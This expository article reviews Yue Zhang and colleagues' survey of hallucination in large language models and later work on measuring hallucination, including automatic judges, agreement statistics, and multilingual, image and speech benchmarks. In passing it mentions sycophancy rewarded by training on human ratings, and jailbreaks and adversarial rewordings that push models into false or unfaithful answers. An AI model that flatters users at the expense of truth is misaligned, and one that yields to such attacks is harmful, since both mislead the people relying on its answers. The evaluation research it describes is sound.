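# Open problems in Yue Zhang's survey of hallucination in large language models

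## The survey and its list of open problems

In research on large language models, hallucination is output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier text or established knowledge. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its false statements often read as smoothly as its true ones, so even experts in fields such as medicine and law can miss them. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) review research on detecting, explaining and reducing hallucination, and end with a list of problems they consider unsolved.

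### Authors and dates

The survey has fifteen authors. The first, Yue Zhang, was a graduate student at Soochow University in China and worked on the survey as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. Three co-authors were also interns there.

Several other researchers are called Yue Zhang, so attributions need checking. The surname alone is even more ambiguous, because the survey cites at least five papers from 2023 as "Zhang et al." and one of its authors is Yu Zhang. Yue Zhang's personal page lists both the survey and a later paper on reducing hallucination, which confirms that the same person led both.

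Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) released *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* as a preprint in September 2023. They submitted it to *Computational Linguistics* in September 2024 and revised it in May 2025, and the journal published it in December 2025. The body of the survey changed a good deal in that time. Its table of representative benchmarks grew from six entries to fourteen, and the authors added scores for newer models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

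The list of open problems hardly changed between the preprint and the journal version. Apart from small wording edits, the only visible difference is the heading of the last item, which was "Others" in the preprint. Every work cited in the list dates from 2023 or earlier. The journal version still uses answers from the July 2023 version of ChatGPT in two illustrations, one about the population of Denver and one about an obscure film. The list therefore reflects what looked open in September 2023, despite the article's later date.

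### Three kinds of hallucination

Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's instruction or from material the user supplied. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a short text about playing basketball with a friend named Hill, and the model's summary calls the friend Lucas. The journal version adds a case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was given several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. It answered "Eihei-ji", which does not appear in the paragraphs. The answer counts as input-conflicting whether or not it is true, because the standard is the supplied text.

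A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins by describing Adam Silver and ends by criticising the "words and actions" of Stern, Silver's predecessor. Zhang and colleagues connect these errors with long answers and long conversations, in which a model can lose track of earlier text.

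A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts world knowledge or cannot be verified against it. For example, when asked for the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, a model names Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. Most of the survey concerns this third kind of hallucination because, Zhang et al. argue, there is no single authoritative source for checking every possible claim, and factual errors do more damage in practical use.

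The clause about unverifiable claims is new in the journal version. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues defined the fact-conflicting kind only as content "not faithful to established world knowledge". By 2025 they also counted all unverifiable content, to set "a clear and actionable standard". They acknowledge that many researchers would exempt an unverifiable statement that fits common sense, such as an idea for a research paper, and they accept that such an idea may be harmless and draw on sound knowledge. They call the question complex and invite further debate.

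The choice of definition matters when comparing hallucination rates. A model that proposes an untested hypothesis has hallucinated under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. Two teams could therefore label the same output, agree about every fact in it, and still report different rates.

Zhang and colleagues also separate hallucination from the faults of ambiguity, incompleteness, bias and under-informativeness. An under-informative model declines to answer questions that it should be able to answer. Declining more often can reduce a model's hallucinations, but it makes the model more under-informative.

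### Four causes

The survey traces hallucination to four causes, which arise at different stages of a model's development and use. The first is missing or false knowledge. The training text may lack a fact, contain an error, or lead the model to treat two names that often occur together as if they were actually related. The second is overconfidence, since models often express more certainty than their accuracy warrants and answer questions beyond their knowledge. The third is training after the initial stage. Fine-tuning a model on example answers that contain facts it never learned teaches it to answer without knowledge, and training on human ratings can reward sycophancy, which is agreement with the user at the expense of truth. The fourth is the way models generate text. They choose one token at a time, often with some randomness, and after an early mistake they may make further false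 statements to stay consistent with it, an effect known as hallucination snowballing.

### The six open problems

The list stands in section 6 of the survey, under the heading "Outlooks". It has six items, and the support behind them is uneven.

Reliable evaluation is the first open problem on the list. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and benchmarks for hallucination take two main forms. Generation benchmarks score the truth of text the model writes, while discrimination benchmarks test whether the model can tell true statements from false ones. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, comes in both forms. One question asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. In the generation form, the model writes an answer, and a person or a program checks it against reference answers. In the discrimination form, the model chooses among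 four options, one of which is that watermelons grow in the stomach.

Citing several studies, Zhang and colleagues write that automatic scores on generation benchmarks do not fully match human labels and are more reliable for some subjects and models than for others. Discrimination benchmarks are easier to score, but Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear how a model's performance on them relates to the truth of its own writing. They cite no study of that relationship and propose no experiment to measure it.

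The journal version of the survey reports results for three models on both HaluEval, which it classes as a discrimination benchmark, and SimpleQA, a generation benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | HaluEval (discrimination) | SimpleQA (generation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 38.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.0% | 24.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 28.9 |

The three models score within four points of one another on HaluEval but almost fifteen points apart on SimpleQA, and the order of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reverses. HaluEval scores are therefore a poor guide to SimpleQA scores for these models, though three models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the two benchmarks use different questions.

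On the second item, multilingual hallucination, the survey recommends that researchers measure hallucination systematically across many languages and study how knowledge passes from widely used languages to those with little training text. The survey cites two studies in which models performed worse in languages with non-Latin scripts, but those studies measured general performance. A third cited study, by Guerreiro and colleagues, examines hallucination only in translation. For factual questions, the only evidence is the Denver example, a question that ChatGPT answered correctly in English and wrongly in Chinese.

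The third item, multimodal hallucination, has better support. Vision-language models combine a language model with a component that processes images, and they sometimes describe objects that a picture does not contain. The survey shows an example in which a model reports a person under a tree where there is nobody. It also cites a study of these object hallucinations, a benchmark for measuring them, and a dataset that also covers wrong descriptions and wrong relations between objects. The authors ask for similar work on audio and video, where they cite papers that extend language models to these media but none on how often the resulting systems hallucinate.

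Model editing changes a stored fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it "may be instrumental" in removing hallucinations. They cite the main methods and name three difficulties: editing models whose internals researchers cannot access, editing through the prompt alone, and making an edit carry over to questions that take several steps of reasoning. They give no figures for how much any method reduces hallucination.

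The fifth item concerns attack and defence. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training, and the authors cite two studies in which jailbreaks drew almost any desired response from a model. They infer that an attacker could produce hallucinations in the same way, and they ask for research on such attacks and on defences against them. One reason they give is that fabricated information might break the law and force a company to shut down its application, though they offer no case or citation for that risk. The other is that attacks test how robust the existing remedies are.

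The last item covers other settings, including agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, often with tools such as search or code execution. The survey gives agents two sentences. It cites two papers as examples of agents that plan in open-ended environments, then says that hallucination in agents brings "brand-new challenges" without describing any. The same item mentions the wording of prompts and cites one study, in which Rawte and colleagues found that hallucination varies with how readable, formal and concrete a prompt is.

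### Honesty, uncertainty and tools

This list does not include honesty, uncertainty or the use of tools. Zhang and colleagues discuss all three in section 5, their review of existing remedies, and describe unsolved difficulties in each. They place training models to admit ignorance among the remedies that developers apply during training, and tools and uncertainty among those applied when the model answers.

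Tools include search engines, databases, calculators and programs that run code. A system can retrieve evidence before the model writes, or a second program can check and correct the answer afterwards. Neither guarantees a true answer. A page from the open internet may be false, and a language model may have written it. The model may underuse evidence that contradicts what it learned in training, and it does worse when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long text. Retrieval and correction also add delay to systems that are already slow.

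The work on uncertainty aims to tell users when to trust an answer. Researchers estimate uncertainty in three main ways, and Zhang and colleagues find a weakness in each:

- The probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens can serve as a measure of confidence, but many commercial providers do not release them.
- A user can ask the model for a confidence score, but models tend to give scores that are too high.
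- A program can sample several answers to one question and compare them. In the preprint's illustration, a model gives the height of Kilimanjaro as 5,895, 5,932 and 5,921 metres, and the disagreement suggests that it is guessing. Comparing whole paragraphs is much harder than comparing numbers, and the authors consider the problem unresolved.

Section 5 also discusses "multi-agent interaction", in which several models debate a question until they agree on an answer. The survey treats this as a remedy for hallucination, whereas its two sentences on agents in section 6 concern hallucination by models that act.

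In a short ethics statement after the survey's conclusion, the authors warn that frequent hallucination could erode public trust, and that a doctor or legal adviser who relies on a false answer could do serious harm. They call for "robust mechanisms" to verify what models produce but do not propose any.

### Zhang's induced hallucinations

Three months after the preprint, Zhang and three of the survey's co-authors proposed a remedy in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023). The remedy changes the decoding step, in which a model uses its probabilities to choose the next token. A revised version of the paper (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) appeared in conference proceedings in April 2025.

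The method starts with a deliberately less factual copy of the model, which the researchers can make by training it further on false statements. At each step of an answer, the original and the copy both assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The program then favours tokens that the original rates highly and penalises those that the copy rates highly. In its simplest form, such a comparison scores each token *x* as

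score(*x*) = log *p*(*x*, original) − log *p*(*x*, less factual copy).

Suppose that, for the question about Afonso II, the original model gives "Urraca" a probability of 0.40 and "Dulce" 0.35, so it would choose the wrong name on its own. The less factual copy gives "Urraca" 0.60 and "Dulce" 0.10. Subtracting the copy's natural log probabilities from the original's gives "Urraca" a score of about −0.4 and "Dulce" about 1.25, so the combined system chooses "Dulce". The subtraction can also favour an absurd token if the copy gives it an even lower probability than the original does, so methods of this type usually consider only tokens that are reasonably likely under the original model.

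Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA with two small open models. They measured MC1, the percentage of questions on which a model gives the one correct option a higher probability than any false one. MC1 rose by 8 points for Llama2-7B-Chat and by 20 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They report that these gains brought the two models level with ChatGPT and GPT-4 respectively.

MC1 is a discrimination score, so these gains do not by themselves show that the models write fewer false statements. The method also needs the model's token probabilities. In the survey, Zhang and colleagues call this a general drawback of decoding methods, because many commercial models return only finished text, and they ask for methods that do not need these probabilities.

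## Checking answers automatically

Zhang and colleagues question automatic scores, which can differ from the labels that people give. Human checking is still the standard, but they note that people also label inconsistently and that researchers must pay for the work again with every new model. Many benchmarks therefore use a language model as an automatic judge to label answers in place of a person. Researchers then need a way to tell whether such a judge is good enough.

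### From an answer to a score

Most checks of long answers follow *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a test that asks language models to write short biographies. It scores single claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A trustworthy check of this kind has five steps.

1. Split the answer into single claims. "Adam Silver, a lawyer, became NBA commissioner in 2014" contains two. Min and colleagues had a language model propose the split and people correct it.
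2. Find evidence for each claim in a named source. They used the English Wikipedia.
3. Label each claim. Their labels were "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant".
4. Have people label a sample. In FActScore, people labelled biographies of 183 individuals from each of three systems, and a second person labelled a tenth of them again.
5. Report agreement. The two people agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine.

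An answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to label each claim. It estimated the models' overall scores with an error of less than 2%. Individual labels can be much less accurate than the overall score, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a judge wrongly rejects ten of those and wrongly accepts ten others, the score is still 60% but a fifth of the labels are wrong. The automatic version may therefore be good enough for comparing models but less reliable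 for identifying which sentences are false.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) checked a similar system claim by claim. The system's labels matched human labels on 76.8% of 500 claims. For 15.4% of the claims, the search step missed evidence that people could find in Wikipedia. The judge still gave the right label in nearly half of those cases, perhaps because it had learned the fact in training, so missed evidence explains only about 9 of the 23 percentage points of disagreement. When the judge only had to compare a short answer of a word or phrase with a reference answer, its accuracy was 95.56%.

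FActScore also assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" claims and found that a Wikipedia sentence directly contradicted only about 43% of them. For another 23%, the relevant page lacked something it would probably have included if it were true. Three of the 30 were labelling errors, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong. A claim can therefore be "not supported" without being false. Equal weighting is also a problem, because a wrong middle name lowers a model's score as much as an invented criminal conviction.

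Another gap is that FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that are right, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining hard prompts. Bang and colleagues correct for this with a second measure, which counts supported claims up to a target of 32. Claude 3 Haiku beat Llama 3.1 405B on precision, 65.2% to 56.9%, but it gave fewer supported claims and fell behind on the combined score, 58.5 to 62.0.

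HalluLens also generates new questions for each evaluation, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. This added little noise for short questions, where the standard deviation of a model's hallucination rate over three runs averaged about one percentage point.

Bang and colleagues also object to the survey's definition, which they think conflates hallucination with factual error. They argue that a model that repeats a mistake in its training text is wrong but has not hallucinated, because hallucination means departing from the training text or the user's input. By this standard, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, is not a hallucination benchmark. The distinction is reasonable, since the two faults may need different remedies, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training text. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, so their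 judge checks long answers in much the same way as FActScore's.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If nearly all answers are true, a judge that calls everything true will agree with people nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two labellers would agree if each kept the same overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. In this invented example, a person and a judge label 100 answers:

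| | Judge: true | Judge: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: true | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Person: hallucinated | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the reference labels agree on 90 of the 100 answers. By chance, both would mark an answer "true" 0.92 × 0.94 = 86.5% of the time and "hallucinated" 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.5% of the time, for an expected agreement of 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. This low figure is fair because the judge found only two of the eight hallucinations. A judge that marked all 100 answers "true" would reach 92% agreement but have a kappa of zero.

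Corrected for chance, FActScore's 96% agreement between labellers for InstructGPT becomes a kappa of about 0.93, and its 88% for PerplexityAI becomes about 0.73. These values assume that both labellers used the three labels in the proportions of the full dataset. The labellers would have agreed by chance more often on PerplexityAI's claims because most of those claims were supported.

### Two critiques from 2025

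Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found two real metrics that behaved like the judge with a kappa of zero, labelling every answer in two sets of dialogues as hallucinated. Most of those answers were hallucinated, so the two metrics largely matched the results of better ones without distinguishing hallucinated answers from the rest.

The study covered 37 models, four datasets and six sets of metrics, which ranged from counts of shared words to GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 matched human labels best on average, scoring 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, and it scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on all five sets of labelled answers. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another. This strongly supports the survey's complaint that reliability varies with the subject. The averages are less informative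 than they look, because Kulkarni and colleagues scored GPT-4 and Critic with one statistic and most of the other metrics with another.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found variation between the models they tested. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. A metric based on similarity of meaning gave them low scores for this, while Critic and GPT-4 gave them higher ones, so the choice of metric could decide whether Gemma seemed to hallucinate more or less than other models. But the researchers had no human labels for these answers. They compared the metrics with human judgments on older answers that came with two of the datasets, so the comparison does not show how well any metric agrees with human judgments on each of the 37 models.

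*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines ROUGE, a score that counts the words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Researchers often use ROUGE to label hallucinations before testing a detection method. Janiak and colleagues chose 200 answers by a small Mistral model to real Google queries, deliberately including many on which ROUGE and an automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. Three people labelled each answer, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.799.

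The paper contradicts itself about the result. In the abstract, ROUGE has high recall and very low precision, meaning that it catches most hallucinations but raises many false alarms. In the body of the preprint, it has high precision and misses many hallucinations. The results table settles the matter in favour of the abstract. Its figures all fit a sample in which people found 70 hallucinations, which gives these counts:

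| | Answers flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The judge and ROUGE caught the same number of hallucinations, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers, since this sample had an unusual number of conflicts.

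Janiak and colleagues then rescored several detection methods, using the judge's labels in place of ROUGE's. They measured each method by the chance that it ranks a random hallucination as riskier than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The largest loss, reported as 45.9%, was for perplexity, which flags an answer when the model assigned low probabilities to its own words. Its score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for the Mistral model on the Google queries. This is a 31.5% drop from the old score; the 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the new one. Averaged over three datasets, the changes were smaller. Perplexity's score fell from 0.737 to 0.570 for Mistral and rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for a small Llama model.

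Length explains much of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold whether or not they were true, so a method that only responded to length looked like a good detector. When Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in the answers, adding no new facts, the ROUGE-based score rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Length is still a somewhat useful signal. Under the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers did nearly as well as the best method for Mistral (0.713 against 0.732), so new detection methods should have to beat that baseline.

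### Judges tested against people

More recent checks of automatic judges are encouraging. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) asked two people to label whether answers were faithful to a supplied text, using 150 examples that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had already judged. The judge's kappa was 0.80 with one person and 0.86 with the other, while the two people had a kappa of 0.79 with each other. Agreement was about as high for answers from the judge's own model as for answers from GPT-5 nano, so there was no sign that the judge favoured its own answers.

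On 150 examples, a kappa near 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. The sample is large enough to rule out a poor judge for this task, but not to show that the judge is better than a second person. It could also miss rare faults, since a mistake that affects one answer in a hundred has about a 22% chance of not appearing. Nor can it show that the judge would do as well on open questions, where it must first find the evidence, and the 76.8% agreement in HalluLens suggests that it might not.

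A judge can also have a high kappa and still err mostly in one direction. Compared with the first person, the judge flagged every hallucination but raised one false alarm for every three correct flags, so a hallucination rate based on its flags would be a third higher than that person's. Compared with the second person, the rate would be about 8% higher. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, GPT-4o mini also flagged more answers than people did (91 versus 70). Anyone who publishes a rate from an automatic judge should report false alarms and missed hallucinations along with kappa.

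Repeating a model's judgment cannot replace human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored each of 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores every time for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, although the people agreed almost perfectly with one another. Both models scored answers too high, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. They also agreed with each other more than with people, so checking the scores with a second similar model would have given false reassurance.

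These were weak, older judges, and they scored the general quality of answers from GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. They did better on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678. Tiwari's study shows that consistency is the wrong thing to measure. It does not show that current judges are unreliable, and the 2026 result for Gemini is evidence against that.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep collecting human labels. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats all true statements as a formal language and everything outside it as hallucination. In this idealised setting, detecting hallucinations is equivalent to working out which language a set of examples comes from, a problem theorists have long known to be hard. The outlook is better when the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, examples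 that human checkers supply.

### Spotting falsehoods and avoiding them

The survey also left open how discrimination scores relate to generation scores. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers measured the FActScore of 14 models on descriptions the models wrote in Chinese, and how accurately the same models could mark the false words in Chinese text given to them. Models that wrote fewer falsehoods tended to be better at marking false words. The researchers suggest that both tasks draw on the model's memory of facts, and note that individual models can depart from the trend.

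This is better evidence than the survey had, but it is a correlation across 14 models in one language. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so general ability could produce the same trend. The correlation also doesn't show whether a given model avoids writing the particular falsehoods it can recognise. In a 2023 study of hallucination snowballing led by Muru Zhang, which the survey cites, models sometimes kept building on early mistakes that they could recognise as mistakes. A sharper test would have each model both write about the same facts and judge claims about them, then count how often it writes a claim that it rejects when shown it.

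Automatic judges share this dependence on memory, because judging an answer is a form of discrimination. A judge that works from memory alone will tend to miss errors on subjects where its knowledge is weak, and another model trained on similar text will probably be weak on the same subjects. This is a good reason to give the judge evidence.

### Rewording the question

Even a perfect judge only scores answers to particular questions, worded in a particular way. The measured hallucination rate may not hold when a user asks the same question differently, so the survey's item on attack and defence also matters for measurement.

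Sharma and colleagues tested this on ten models, giving each the evidence needed to answer. They searched for rewordings that kept a question's meaning but made the answer less faithful to that evidence. They found such rewordings for every model, though some models were much more robust than others. Larger models were not consistently more robust, even where they were more accurate on the original questions. The study left out the largest reasoning models.

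Because the researchers looked for damaging rewordings, their results are close to the worst case and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary paraphrase causes trouble. Some of the failures were also not hallucinations in the survey's sense. Many were refusals to answer, which Zhang and colleagues would call under-informativeness. In one example, a model named five subsidiaries of a company under the original wording and only three under the new one, which they would call incompleteness. There is also some doubt about whether the rewordings kept the same meaning, since the judge that checked this had a kappa of only 0.68 and 0.64 with the two people, who agreed with each other at 0.63.

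Benchmark designers can account for this sensitivity with modest extra effort by asking each question in several ordinary wordings and reporting the spread of results along with the average. If two models differ by less than that spread, their ranking may depend on how the designers phrased the questions.

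## Other languages, other media and agents

Translating a question changes its wording more than any paraphrase does. In one of the survey's examples, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for Denver's population in the 2020 census. It gave the correct figure, 715,522, when asked in English and a wrong one when asked in Chinese. When they asked in English for an answer in Chinese, it gave 704,621, which is also wrong.

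ChatGPT gave the incorrect figure 704,621 in Chinese after answering the same question correctly in English. This suggests that using Chinese caused the error, but chance could also explain it, since models usually choose their words with some randomness and the survey shows only one answer to each version of the question. A question about a Chinese city might even have given the opposite result. One fact is not enough to estimate the average gap between languages.

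### Comparing languages fairly

A fair comparison asks a model the same questions in every language, because otherwise one language may have harder questions. People also need to check the translations, since a mistranslation can make a true claim false. For example, the German "Billion" means a thousand times as much as the English "billion". The judge also needs to be tested against human labels in each language. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which covers English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, models detected hallucinations best in English and worst in Hindi. A judge with that weakness would make Hindi answers look better or worse than they are.

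Few benchmarks meet all three conditions. *BHRAM-IL* (2025) has parallel questions in English and four Indian languages for all but one of its nine types of task. It also counts an answer in the wrong language as a hallucination, so its overall rates mix false statements with a different fault. In *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), researchers gave models identical claims in eight languages and defined the language gap as

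gap = score in English − average score in the other seven languages,

where the score is the chance that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one. They took the translations from an existing dataset and did not review them, so translation errors could account for part of any gap.

The broadest measurement covers more languages by using different questions for each. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 11 open models in 30 languages. They chose 25,685 articles from the Wikipedias in those languages and had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions that the articles answer. A detector then compared each model's answer with the article and marked the hallucinated tokens.

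Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. About 600 of the flags are right, and those 600 are three-quarters of the hallucinated tokens, so an estimated 800 tokens, or 8%, are hallucinated.

The models' average hallucination rates across the 30 languages ranged from 7% to 12%. The rates did not correlate with how much text a language has online. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.81%. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more training text, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens but not a higher proportion of them.

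This is weaker evidence of equal reliability than it looks. The questions may differ in difficulty, since the Sindhi ones came from Sindhi articles and the Hebrew ones from Hebrew articles. People labelled hallucinations in only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), all of which have plenty of training text. For the other 25, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated the detector's precision and recall from errors they had GPT-4 insert. If the detector in the worked example had a recall of 0.5 on natural errors, the true rate would be 12% instead of 8%.

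The researchers tested this shortcut in the five languages with human labels, where the rates based on GPT-4's labels correlated with those based on human labels at 0.83. But five people had labelled the same 50 texts in each language, and for those texts the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed most with GPT-4, which biases the comparison in GPT-4's favour. The correlation also cannot show that the method works in a language like Sindhi.

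They also found that models supporting more languages hallucinate more. The correlation is 0.88 with a p-value of 0.049, which implies only about five data points. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so their rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

By contrast, the earlier paper *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) found that hallucination rates differed between languages with much training text and those with little. It had models write biographies in 19 languages and scored them with an extended version of FActScore. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither refutes the other.

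*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) supplies artificial hallucinations in 215 languages but measures models' hallucination rates in only four: English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

Consistency between languages is easier to measure because it needs no reference answers. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked four open models for the same facts in several languages, sampled 20 answers to each question, and compared how often each answer appeared. They measured the difference as a distance, which is zero when a model gives the same answers equally often in both languages. The distance averaged 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was smallest for questions about capitals (0.13) and largest for questions about occupations (0.41).

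Some of this variation is harmless, since a person can have two occupations and two batches of answers in one language would also differ a little by chance. Consistent answers can also be wrong. But when a question has one right answer, a large distance between languages means the model is often wrong in at least one of them.

### Warning signs inside the model

If the signs of hallucination inside a model were the same in every language, developers could train a detector in a language with many labelled examples and use it in others. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested this with English and Arabic. They translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and checked the translation by hand, keeping 772 of the 817 questions. Six models answered in both languages, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. They then trained a small neural network to predict those labels from each model's internal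 activity and token probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of times the detector ranked a hallucination as riskier than a correct answer, which is the measure Janiak and colleagues used. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Tested in Arabic, trained in Arabic | Tested in Arabic, trained in English | Tested in English, trained in English | Tested in English, trained in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
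| ALLaM | 64.7 | 50.7 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| SILMA | 78.9 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 43.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.6 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Ministral | 79.4 | 63.4 | 71.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 59.7 |
| Aya | 76.0 | 73.4 | 82.9 | 57.3 |

The signs carried over almost completely in Phi-4-mini and not at all in SILMA, a model adapted for Arabic. In Aya, they carried over well from English to Arabic but poorly from Arabic to English. With 193 test questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so only the large differences are meaningful.

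A developer therefore cannot assume that an English detector will work in Arabic, and has to test it on each model. When Alansari and colleagues moved a detector between languages, they rescaled the measurements for each language separately. A developer who did the same would first need a batch of answers in the new language, though the answers would not need labels.

Their introduction cites two papers for the claim that hallucination rates are often higher in languages with less training text. One of them, by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, found no such correlation.

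### Images and speech

The survey's main evidence on other media concerns object hallucinations, such as describing a person under a tree who isn't in the image. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that vision-language models built on large language models produce more of these than smaller models do. One plausible reason is that a large language model strongly associates things that often appear together, so it may mention a sink in a kitchen even when the image doesn't show one.

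A test for object hallucination should include questions about absent objects as well as present ones, since a model that always answers "yes" will be right about every object that is present. Wrong answers are harder to interpret when a question needs outside knowledge. If a model is shown a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and gives the wrong year for its completion, it may have failed to recognise the tower, or it may have the date wrong. Asking it to name the tower in the photograph tests recognition, and asking in text alone when the Eiffel Tower was completed tests knowledge. If it gets both right, the error is in combining them.

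Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CCHall*, combined images with languages. (The first author is Yongheng Zhang, not the Yue Zhang who led the survey.) They took 3,600 items from four image datasets and had Gemini 1.5 Pro insert plausible objects that were not in the pictures. Each item pairs an English answer with one in another language, drawn from nine that range from French to Welsh and Swahili. Google Translate produced the translations and people checked them. The model must sort each pair into one of four categories:

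- both answers are correct;
- only the English answer is correct;
- both are wrong in the same way;
- both are wrong in different ways.

Guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 67.1% when asked directly and 77.5% with the best prompting method the researchers tried. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 44.5% when asked directly, and four small open models scored between 34% and 38%.

Guessing is too low a baseline here, though. A model could ignore the picture and check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, which would narrow the four categories to two. If the categories are equally common, it would then score about 50% by guessing between those two. The open models did very badly, scoring below even this baseline, and GPT-4o's 67.1% is only moderate.

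CCHall is also a discrimination benchmark, so it does not measure how often these models invent objects in their own descriptions. Yongheng Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 framework by Yan and colleagues for checking whether hallucination benchmarks are valid. Such checks should include repeatability, because a ranking of models means little if a second run or a harmless rewording changes it.

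In *CCFQA*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the kind of comparison that can separate errors in recognising speech from gaps in knowledge. They selected 1,800 factual questions from two existing datasets and had GPT-4.1 translate them, for a total of eight languages. People checked the Chinese, English and Japanese versions directly and the others by translating them back. Native speakers recorded each question in each language and repeated any recordings that a speech recogniser flagged as poor.

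The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in writing and that its audio version answered correctly from speech, according to an automatic judge.

| Language | Text | Speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 74.7 | 7.3 |
| Spanish | 76.3 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| French | 73.7 | 40.4 | 33.3 |
| Mandarin | 63.6 | 36.6 | 27.0 |
| Japanese | 63.4 | 39.5 | 23.9 |
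| Cantonese | 59.0 | 17.8 | 41.2 |
| Korean | 55.3 | 28.9 | 26.4 |
| Russian | 42.0 | 28.2 | 13.8 |
| Average | 64.4 | 40.4 | 24.0 |

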